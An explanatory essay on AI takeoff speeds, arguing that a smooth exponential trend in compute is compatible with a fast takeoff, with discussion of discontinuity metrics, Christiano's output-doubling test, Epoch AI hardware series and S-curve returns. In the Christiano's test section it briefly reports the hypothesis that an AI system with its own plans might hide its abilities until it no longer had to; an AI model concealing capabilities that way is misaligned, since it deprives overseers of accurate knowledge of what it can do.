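# Why a smooth exponential hardware trend is compatible with a fast AI takeoff

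## Continuity and speed are different properties

Computers have become cheaper and faster at an unusually regular pace for decades. People who study AI usually track this through *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Price-performance* is how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. A quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate takes the same time to double no matter how large it is, and this time is called its *doubling time*. The best-known example is Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings.

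Compute is only an input to AI. The *returns to compute* are how much a stated measure of capability rises when developers multiply compute by a given factor. Because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, researchers also use *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Capability is harder to measure. One attempt is the *time horizon*, proposed by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and defined an AI system's horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate falls to 50%. A system with a one-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Another measure is the *human range*, the span from weak to best human performance on a task, which researchers can sometimes express in doublings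 of compute.

*Takeoff* is the passage from AI of roughly human ability, or somewhat below it, to AI far beyond it. This section is about how long takeoff lasts and how AI ability grows during it, not when it begins, which is a question of "timelines". A *fast takeoff* lasts months to a few years, whether ability grows smoothly or in jumps. A *discontinuity* is a single advance that jumps far above what past progress would have predicted, and so is worth many years of earlier progress on the same measure. A *continuous takeoff* is one without discontinuities.

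A smooth curve can be steep, so even if AI capability follows hardware, a steady hardware trend does not imply that AI will change the world gradually, with plenty of time to adjust. People often infer that it does, because price-performance has improved along a fairly steady exponential for decades and AI capability depends heavily on compute. But an exponential with a doubling time of twenty years is exactly as smooth as one with a doubling time of two months. Over a decade, the first grows by about 40% and the second by a factor of a billion billion. People in this debate have compared the situation to the face of Mount Everest, where neighbouring points hardly differ in height but the slope is too steep to ski safely.

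That is an argument about what a smooth trend permits. It gives no reason to think that a fast takeoff is likely.

### How "slow" came to mean "smooth"

Part of the confusion comes from the words "slow" and "fast". In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated AI takeoff with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected one that might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Hanson's side became known as the "slow" one, but Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) points out that he thought AI could make the economy double within months. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project would get far ahead of all the others.

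In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time it takes to go from a system of roughly human level to one vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A two-year takeoff, which is fast in the sense given above, is moderate by Bostrom's definition.

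In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had taken over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson, defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. The definition sets no total duration, and any takeoff that doesn't meet it is fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, while today's world economy, by Alexander's figure, needs about 25 years to double. So even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval with no precedent in economic history. A wiki table, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, lists his scenario as having an intelligence explosion (a run in which AI drives its own improvement ever faster) but no discontinuity. Christiano's scenario is slow only compared with a sudden jump out of an otherwise ordinary world.

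In 2019, Barnett had suggested "continuous" as a better word for a takeoff roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress. Generated faces show why this word is better. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks against each other, produced poor black-and-white pictures of human faces. By late 2018, they produced nearly photorealistic ones. Each paper improved a little on the one before and used more compute, and no project leapt far ahead, so progress was continuous even though it took only about four years.

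Barnett notes problems with the new term, "continuous", as well. Some readers preferred "gradual", since a mathematically continuous function can still rise almost vertically. The term also leaves unclear which past trend to extrapolate. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Other writers began using "continuous, but fast" for growth that follows a single accelerating curve.

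Even so, the old usage, which ties speed to continuity, persists. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) weighs "slow, continuous" takeoff against "fast, discontinuous" takeoff, as though those were the only combinations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a human can.) The post was responding to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had spoken only of slow takeoff. It added "continuous" on the assumption that he probably meant that too. The online textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a fast takeoff as dramatic improvement over perhaps days or even hours, and then describes it mathematically as growth whose rate keeps rising. The first description concerns how long takeoff lasts, and the second concerns the shape of the growth curve. A plain exponential that doubled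 every day would be extremely fast even though its growth rate stayed constant, while an economy whose growth rose gradually from 1% to 2% a year over a century would be slow even though its growth rate kept rising.

In 2025, seven years after Christiano's definition, people were still complaining that policymakers would hear "slow takeoff" and conclude that they had a long time. Part of the complaint was that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI that improves gradually starts helping with AI research earlier.

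*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates the hypothesis of a "sudden emergence" of AGI from that of an "explosive aftermath". AGI could arrive in small steps and still be followed by very rapid change.

### The four combinations

Speed and continuity vary independently, which leaves four kinds of takeoff.

| | Continuous | Discontinuous |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Capability stays on its trend, and the trend runs from near-human to far beyond human within months or a few years | One advance leaps far above the trend, and AI is far beyond human ability soon afterwards |
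| **Slow** | Capability stays on its trend and needs decades to cover the same distance | One advance leaps far above the trend, and progress then crawls or stalls for decades |

Technological change has been roughly continuous and slow in some cases and abrupt in others. British output grew so evenly through the Industrial Revolution that the chart Alexander reproduces shows only a smooth exponential. The change was enormous but took generations. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then jumped to around 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945.

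The same survey contains good cases of a jump paired with slow progress. Builders had needed seven thousand years to get from structures of five metres to structures of thirteen. Around 2650 BC the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres, and about a century later the record stood at 146.5. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It apparently took forty years for a ship that was larger on many measures to appear. An AI equivalent would be a single brilliant trick that matched a decade of ordinary work but was followed by little further progress.

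Progress can be both fast and continuous, which the inference from hardware overlooks. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it climbs from 5 to 15, its makers get a paper in a third-tier journal, and in the year it climbs from 66 to 200, it transforms society, though the growth rate is the same in both years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI systems that take over software research and make it accelerate, and adds that the analysis does not depend on any discontinuous jumps in capability. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds the arguments for a large jump unconvincing, but grants that a feedback loop from AI to AI research "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last.

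### What the size of a discontinuity measures

AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for what it can teach about AI, has done the most systematic work on continuity. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to get from the previous record to the new one, minus the years that actually passed. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development brings it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

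For an exponential trend the same procedure gives

size = log₂(jump) × doubling time − time elapsed

where "jump" is the ratio of the new record to the old one. If the advance comes overnight, the last term is zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress on the previous trend, and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. A system that is suddenly 32 times better than its predecessor on some measure has jumped ahead by five doublings. On a trend that doubles every 24 months, like Moore's law, that is ten years of progress, which just qualifies as substantial. On a trend that doubles every 3.6 months (about tenfold growth a year, roughly the recent pace of AI time horizons), the same jump is only 18 months of progress, well short of the ten-year threshold.

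On a trend that doubles every 3.6 months, an advance would have to be about ten billion times better than the last one to count as a ten-year discontinuity. If the time horizon jumped overnight from one hour to a thousand hours, about half a working year, anyone who managed programmers would notice. But the jump would equal only three years of progress at the previous rate, short of the ten needed to make the list.

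Suppose a quantity grows along a steady exponential, with no jumps, and doubles every T years. After t years it has doubled t/T times, which the formula converts into (t/T) × T = t years of progress. Subtracting the t years that have passed gives a discontinuity of zero. Because T cancels out, this is true whether the quantity doubles every century or every week.

A change of pace does not register as a discontinuity for long either. When a series enters a faster mode of growth, AI Impacts waits for two surprising points in a row and then starts a new trend at the third. This is a sensible way to look for surprises, but it soon makes the new pace the baseline. In land speed records, for example, progress went from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164 around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. Measured against average progress across all the records, no single record was more than ten years early,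 though splitting them into several shorter trends gives four jumps of between 12 and 25 years. According to Grace, the brightest artificial light improved by around half a percent a year until the 1940s, and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. Its doubling time fell from about 140 years to about 13 months. Argon flashes, at the start of the change, measured as a large discontinuity, but Grace judged the departure from the earlier trend too unclear to call it robust.

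The size of a discontinuity also depends on which curve the researcher fits. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships used for comparison had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Anyone who fits an accelerating curve to AI progress could likewise see an extremely fast takeoff and find no discontinuity.

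The method identifies advances that a careful extrapolator would have missed, so it makes sense to correct for the pace of the trend. It was not designed to measure speed, and finding no discontinuity does not mean that there is plenty of time to respond.

### Christiano's test

Christiano's test looks more promising as a guide to speed because it is stated in years. However, those years define an order of events, so the total length of a takeoff remains fairly open.

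Suppose world output grows by 3% a year for three years, by 83% in the fourth year and by 100% in the fifth. Output doubles over the first four years before it doubles within a single year, so this takeoff counts as slow under the test. Yet annual growth rises from an ordinary 3% to 100% in just two years.

That path meets the literal definition, but Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year doubling, and so on for similar pairs, which rules the path out. A path in the spirit of his view would have output double in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one. Growth would start at 9% a year, already about three times today's rate, and the one-year doubling would be complete seven years after the eight-year doubling ended. If the halving continued, the next doublings would take six months, three months and six weeks, and all the remaining doublings together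 would fit into one further year. Physical limits would break the pattern at some point, but every stretch of the curve passes the test.

A takeoff that passes the test comes with a warning, because the economy must already be behaving very strangely before it starts to double every year. Yudkowsky doubts that the warning would come, and Alexander sets out two of his reasons. Regulators can keep a working technology such as the self-driving car off the roads for years, so output may not reflect what AI can already do. An AI system with plans of its own might also hide its abilities until it no longer had to. In either case, capability could grow smoothly while output grew at its usual few percent a year. The takeoff would then fail Christiano's test and count as fast, because the test measures economic output, which can differ from capability in both how fast and how smoothly it grows.

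Neither label fits well if world output never doubles within one year. Barnett calls this case "no takeoff", though AI could still far exceed human ability.

### What the base rate supports

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century's progress in at least one trend. About 32% of the trends contained such a jump, and these jumps averaged 0.001 per trend per year. AI Impacts sought out trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

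At a rate of one in a thousand per year, a given measure has about a 3% chance of a century-sized jump in the next thirty years. That is a fair starting point, but the modern rate may be higher, because the average covers long stretches of history and most of the discontinuities in the collection fall after 1800. Before the full survey, AI Impacts had written of an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". Grace concluded in 2020 that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

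So the record gives decent support to the expectation that the next AI system will probably land near the trend line through earlier ones. The two AI trends in the collection fit that expectation. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people regard as the start of the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was very short.

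The base rate gives no information about the slope of the line. The survey does contain some evidence on changes of slope, and it is less reassuring. By Grace's count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, compared with 12 that had a robust century-sized jump. In 14 of those 15, a change of rate coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the selection of trends inflates this count as much as it inflates the count of jumps. Still, a forecaster who uses the survey to dismiss a sudden jump should also consider its evidence on changes of rate.

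AI Impacts leaves some events out of its base rate, including the first step in any measure that begins at zero. Its example is the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. Measured in years of past progress, that step is infinitely large because there was no earlier progress, but it is uninteresting. The project also excludes any data point with fewer than two earlier points, because it takes at least two points to define a trend.

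This matters for AI because much of the discussion concerns things no machine has done before. AI Impacts argues that the exclusion makes little difference, because an important new ability would also produce a jump on some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right for most inventions, provided somebody has been tracking the broader measure, but AI Impacts acknowledges that it may not have looked properly at very broad ones. For AI, a scale such as the time horizon partly avoids this problem. A system that fails every week-long task scores zero on a test of week-long tasks, but it still has a horizon of some minutes or hours, and the next system's horizon can be plotted on the same chart.

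## The arithmetic of steady doubling

In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, each term is one more than the sum of all the earlier terms. For example, 16 is one more than 1 + 2 + 4 + 8. If a chip industry doubled its output every year, it would therefore make more each year than in all previous years combined, even though its growth rate stayed the same.

To see why this always works, take the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ and put an extra 1 in front. The two ones make 2, which joins the 2 already there to make 4, which joins the 4 to make 8, and so on until everything has merged into a single 2ⁿ. Without the extra 1, the sum must be one less:

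1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

The difference of 1 arises only because the series has a first term. If the series runs backwards forever, as in …, ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4, the terms before the 4 add up to exactly 4. On an idealised exponential curve with no starting point, each doubling time adds exactly as much as all the time before it.

Real quantities rarely double in regular steps, so consider growth by any factor g. A stock S that grows by a factor g over some period gains (g − 1)S, which is more than everything that existed before if g is above 2. The new part makes up 1 − 1/g of the final stock, which is half for a doubling, two-thirds for a tripling and four-fifths for fivefold growth.

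Steady doubling works the same way outside computing. Savings at 3% interest double in a little over 23 years, so they grow more in any 24-year period than in all the years before it. The equivalent period for AI compute is currently under a year.

### Four trends that are easy to confuse

Most public data on AI hardware comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. "The growth of AI compute" could refer to any of four series in that data, which grow at very different rates.

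Price-performance grows most slowly. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The result has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36% to 66% a year, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Twelve quarters with one big change of generation are weak evidence for a steady rate, but a longer comparison gives some support. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 was at launch in 2016, which also works out to about 49% a year.

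The second series is the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, 2026). In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, because the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. An earlier fit by Epoch AI gave 3.3-fold a year because it began in 2022 and included that surge. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Individual suppliers' sales are much more erratic than the total. For example, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

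Adding up all those sales gives the third series, the total stock, usually measured in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its rated number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). By the end of 2025 the stock had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) puts the stock's growth at 2.6-fold for the year to mid-2026. The total stock is the smoothest of the four series because one unusual quarter barely changes a running total. Epoch AI's longer series for Nvidia chips alone grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019.

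The fourth series is the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four- to sixfold), which is a doubling every 5.2 months and about 10,000-fold in total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found growth of 4.1-fold a year since 2010, using a somewhat different set of models. The trend is a line through a scatter of models released at irregular intervals. Its recent end is the least certain, because developers have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but newer models have probably passed it.

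| Series | Latest growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.5-fold | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| Total stock | 2.6-fold | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5-fold | 5 months | 1.4 years |

Over five years, the first row compounds to about sevenfold and the last to about three-thousandfold. People who picture AI hardware as Moore's law carrying on as usual have something like the first row in mind. (AI time horizons have recently doubled faster than any of the four.)

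Hardware growth can look uneven over short periods. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. In February 2025, the record went from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in one step, when the Colossus 1 site in Memphis expanded. That step equals seven months of progress at the trend rate, but five and a half months had passed since the previous record, so by AI Impacts' formula for discontinuities it came about six weeks ahead of schedule.

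### How much of the stock is new

If the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, manufacturers sold two-thirds of the year-end total that year. They sold about 13 million H100-equivalents, compared with fewer than 7 million in all earlier years combined. By Li's more recent figure of 2.6-fold growth, the year to mid-2026 supplied about 62% of the total, or 1.6 times as much as all the years before it.

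These shares change fairly little under different assumptions. New chips take time to install, so the stock in operation is smaller than the stock sold. Epoch AI puts it at about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. For the one-quarter case, its quarterly sales table shows about 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2025, of which about 11.6 million, or 70%, were sold in the four quarters ending that month. The table starts in 2022 and leaves out some manufacturers in the early years, but if it had missed a million H100-equivalents of older chips, the share would still be about 66%. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, and doing so would raise the share of new compute a little.

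A bigger uncertainty is how to measure capacity. H100-equivalents measure theoretical operations per second, and chips differ in how much of that performance they deliver in practice. Li also estimated the capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold over the same year. By that measure, about 78% of the capacity at the end of the year was new.

The share of the stock that is less than a year old has been falling slightly, and the general rule gives a reason to expect this. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year for long enough, the stock ends up growing 2.5-fold a year too, and the new share settles at 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. The stock grew faster than that in 2025 partly because of the lasting effect of the 2023 surge, when sales grew sixfold and left very little old stock relative to the new chips.

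Because of the same lag, the stock would keep growing for some time if sales stopped rising. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, sales run at a rate of about 0.92 times the current stock per year (0.92 is the natural logarithm of 2.5). If manufacturers froze their output at that level, the stock would still nearly double over the next twelve months. Percentage growth would then slow each year, as the same annual addition became a smaller fraction of the total.

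By the same arithmetic, if each year's largest training run uses five times as much compute as the previous year's, the newest uses four times as much as all the previous years' largest runs combined. This only gives a sense of scale, because training compute isn't a stock that carries over from one run to the next.

### Spending and better chips

Only part of this growth comes from better hardware. The computing power sold in a quarter equals spending multiplied by price-performance, the computing power each dollar buys. If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.49-fold, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold. That agrees with Epoch AI's separate finding that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year.

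Because the two factors multiply, counting doublings is the fair way to compare their contributions. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is about 1.3 doublings. Better price-performance supplies nearly 0.6 of them and extra spending a little over 0.7, so spending accounts for somewhat more than half. Across the confidence interval for price-performance, spending's share ranges from about 45% to about two-thirds.

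The mix of higher spending and better chips has changed a great deal from year to year. Epoch AI's figures on chip purchases add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. Spending tripled in 2024, while the average dollar bought only 23% more performance than the year before. In 2025 spending rose by about 63%, and the average dollar bought 91% more performance. Higher spending therefore accounted for most of the growth in 2024, and better chips accounted for most of it in 2025. The total grew fairly steadily because these two unsteady trends happened to offset each other, which they may not continue to do.

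Growth in training compute depends even more on spending. The cost of training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year while their compute has grown fivefold, so bigger budgets account for almost four-fifths of the doublings. Part of the rest comes from training for longer, which also costs money. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every thirteen, so spending accounts for about 70% of those doublings.

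Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long. Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. At 70% growth a year, it would equal the whole of world output in about nine years. So far, the biggest developers have been able to expand faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its AI spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. If spending levelled off, the amount of computing power sold each year would grow only as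 fast as price-performance, which takes nearly six years to rise tenfold.

### An exponential looks the same everywhere

The history of Moore's law is a good reason not to read too much into any of these doublings. The law held through the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. Five doublings a decade make a factor of 32, so in each of those decades the number of transistors on a chip rose by 31 times its level at the start of the decade. An engineer in 1979 or 1989 could have correctly predicted that growth in the next decade would far exceed all previous growth, yet no takeoff followed in either case.

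The objection rests on a property of the curve. If a quantity x doubles every T years, then

x(t + s) = 2^(s/T) × x(t)

Moving s years along the curve has the same effect as changing the units, so nobody can tell from the shape alone whether they are near the beginning or the end. On an ordinary chart, an exponential looks almost flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upwards. This bend always falls within the last few doublings before the chart stops, so on a chart that ends in 2016 it appears a few doublings before 2016. People often mistake it for a sign of where they are on the curve, but on a logarithmic axis there is no bend.

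The finding that two-thirds of the compute stock was new at the end of 2025 follows directly from the growth rate. A laboratory that went from two chips to six would have the same share of new compute. The doubling time has shortened since the early microchips, but that only makes the same pattern repeat more often.

Large additions to the world's compute start to matter when they are measured against a fixed requirement. The compute needed to do a human's job, for example, does not grow just because chip sales do. Suppose that running enough AI systems to do all the work of some profession takes a fixed amount of compute, and that the world has a thousandth of it. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 1% of the requirement after 2.4 years, 10% after 4.8, all of it after 7.2 and ten times the requirement after 9.6. The growth rate stays the same throughout. But members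 of the profession would have little reason to notice anything for most of the first five years, and the second half of the requirement would arrive in the last nine months before year 7.2.

Misjudging how much compute is required changes the date of the transition but not its speed. If the profession's work takes ten times as much compute as expected, the transition happens 2.4 years later, and the last half still arrives in nine months. Better algorithms would shorten the 7.2-year passage by lowering the requirement over time. If compute grew only as fast as price-performance, the passage would take about 17 years. The example also makes the large assumption that suitable AI systems exist and need only enough chips to run on.

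Some uses of compute have no fixed requirement. If two trading firms compete on the speed of their calculations and both double their computing power every year, neither gains on the other, however large the additions become. Other uses have a requirement that grows as the work proceeds. If each step in some ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, a stock of compute that grows 2.6-fold a year allows one step every 2.4 years, which is a steady pace.

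## How a smooth input can produce a rapid change in capability

How fast AI ability rises depends on how compute grows over time and on how ability responds to compute. If compute at time t is C(t), capability on some task is f(C(t)), where f is the function that turns compute into ability. Working out how long AI takes to cross the human range requires very little knowledge of f. Suppose a system needs an amount C₁ of compute to match a weak human performer and C₂ to match the best one. Compute has to grow by a factor of C₂/C₁ in between, which is D = log₂(C₂/C₁) doublings, and each doubling takes T years. So

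duration = D × T

Crossing a range of five doublings takes ten years if compute doubles every two years, and five months if it doubles every month. The formula assumes that T stays constant and that more compute never makes the system worse. The gap and the doubling time must also refer to the same kind of compute, such as training compute.

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) calculates the length of takeoff as distance divided by average speed. The distance runs from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess is that covering this distance takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. If effective compute grows by half an order of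 magnitude a year, doubling about every seven months, the transition would take eight years. This estimate leaves out any help that AI gives to its own development.

The table applies the formula to a narrow gap and a wide one. The last column rearranges the formula to give the widest gap each trend can cross in a year.

| Doubling time of compute | Gap of one order of magnitude | Gap of four orders of magnitude | Widest gap crossed in one year |
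|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6.6 years | 27 years | 1.4-fold |
| 9 months | 2.5 years | 10 years | 2.5-fold |
| About 5 months (fivefold growth a year) | 1.4 years | 5.7 years | 5-fold |

The top row is the pace of Moore's law. It is also close to the longer record of performance per dollar, which Epoch AI found doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics chips typically used in machine-learning research. The other two rows match the recent growth of computing power sold and of the largest training runs.

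The top row shows that cheaper chips from Moore's law could produce a fast takeoff on their own only if the human range on important tasks is very narrow. With a 24-month doubling time, compute grows by a factor of about 1.4 in one year and 2.8 in three. AI could therefore cross the human range in one year only if the range is no wider than a factor of 1.4, and in three years only if it is no wider than 2.8. Using the more recent doubling time of 1.7 years raises the one-year limit only to 1.5.

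Cheaper chips usually come alongside better algorithms and bigger training budgets. Davidson's framework counts all three, and their doublings add up. Price-performance that doubles every 24 months contributes half a doubling a year. Davidson put software progress at roughly one doubling a year, and a training budget that doubled every year would add another. Their combined effect would double 2.5 times a year, or once every 4.8 months, and grow tenfold in 16 months.

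Effective compute grows more slowly when one source of its growth runs out. Davidson expected it to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once the largest training run could no longer take a bigger share of the world's AI chips. If the faster phase lasted two years, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 8.5 years to cross, compared with 5.7 at the initial speed. But a developer could cross a gap of only a factor of 1.4 by renting 40% more chips, without waiting for any trend. Davidson's shortest takeoffs, of under a year, come partly from cases where the gap is small and the leading developer still has plenty of room to expand.

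### The shape of the returns

The formula gives the length of the crossing but not what it looks like from inside, which depends on f.

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of compute adds the same amount to capability. Capability is a + b × log₂(C), where C is compute and T is its doubling time in years. Because log₂(C) rises by 1 every T years, capability rises linearly. For example, if a test score gains three points per doubling and compute doubles every nine months, the score rises four points a year. People who expect exponential hardware growth to bring gradual change are usually picturing something like this, and they are right if returns are logarithmic on the measure they care about.

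If returns instead follow a power law, with capability proportional to C^α, then each doubling of compute multiplies capability by 2^α, and capability grows exponentially with a doubling time of T/α. If compute doubles every nine months, capability doubles every 18 months when α is ½ and every four and a half months when α is 2.

Neither shape can hold forever for a success rate, which has to stay between 0% and 100%. The usual choice there is an S-curve in the logarithm of compute:

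success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is compute counted in doublings, x₀ is the point at which the system succeeds half the time, and k is the steepness of the curve. Each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by e^k. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% success and 9 to 1 at 90%, which is 81 times higher. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k doublings.

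Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted curves of this kind to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. In their recommended method, the odds rose with roughly the square of compute, which corresponds to a k of about 1.4. Raising the odds 81-fold then takes nine times the compute, or 3.2 doublings. That would take 16 months if compute grew fivefold a year, and more than six years if it doubled every 24 months. The odds here are based on the share of the total improvement that the training would ever deliver. The fitted ceiling was a pass rate of about 61% on the test problems, so the curve can rise steeply and still level off well short of mastery.

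The start of an S-curve gives little warning of what follows. With the same steepness, raising the success rate from 1% to 10% takes about 1.7 doublings of the input, or roughly nine months at fivefold annual growth. Over the next sixteen months, the success rate rises from 10% to 90%.

The middle of an S-curve is also misleading because it is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the same reinforcement-learning runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over the range of compute they covered. When the team extended the runs to nearly twice as much compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming flattened out as the S-curve predicted. A good fit to past results therefore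 doesn't establish which shape later results will follow, even over the next doubling of compute.

A broad measure of capability can also rise much more gradually than performance on the individual tasks it covers. Suppose AI goes from mostly failing to mostly passing each of a thousand tasks within three doublings. If the midpoints of these transitions are spread evenly over thirteen doublings, the average score rises in a nearly straight line for most of that range, but if they are bunched together, the average rises about as quickly as the score on each task. How abruptly AI spreads through an economy depends partly on how bunched the midpoints are for real tasks.

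### Long chains of steps

Many useful jobs consist of a long series of steps, any of which can ruin the result. This is the standard illustration of how a small improvement can matter a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the basic mathematics. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps it completes with success rate s is

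H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A system that is 99% reliable at each step finishes a 200-step task 13% of the time. Raising its reliability to 99.9% per step increases that to 82%, and the length of task it can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

For small error rates, the formula simplifies to H ≈ 0.69/ε, where ε is the chance of an error at each step and H is the number of steps a system can complete in a row with 50% success. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the chain, and the length can keep doubling while the gains in per-step reliability shrink. To complete chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps half the time, a system needs per-step reliability of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. On a test of single steps, the successive gains of 21, 13, 8 and 4 points would look like stagnation.

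Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps in a row several 2025 models could carry out. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then asked it to add up the numbers for a list of words. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words in one go with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. If errors were independent, those results would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step. A test of single additions would need many thousands of questions to tell the two models apart.

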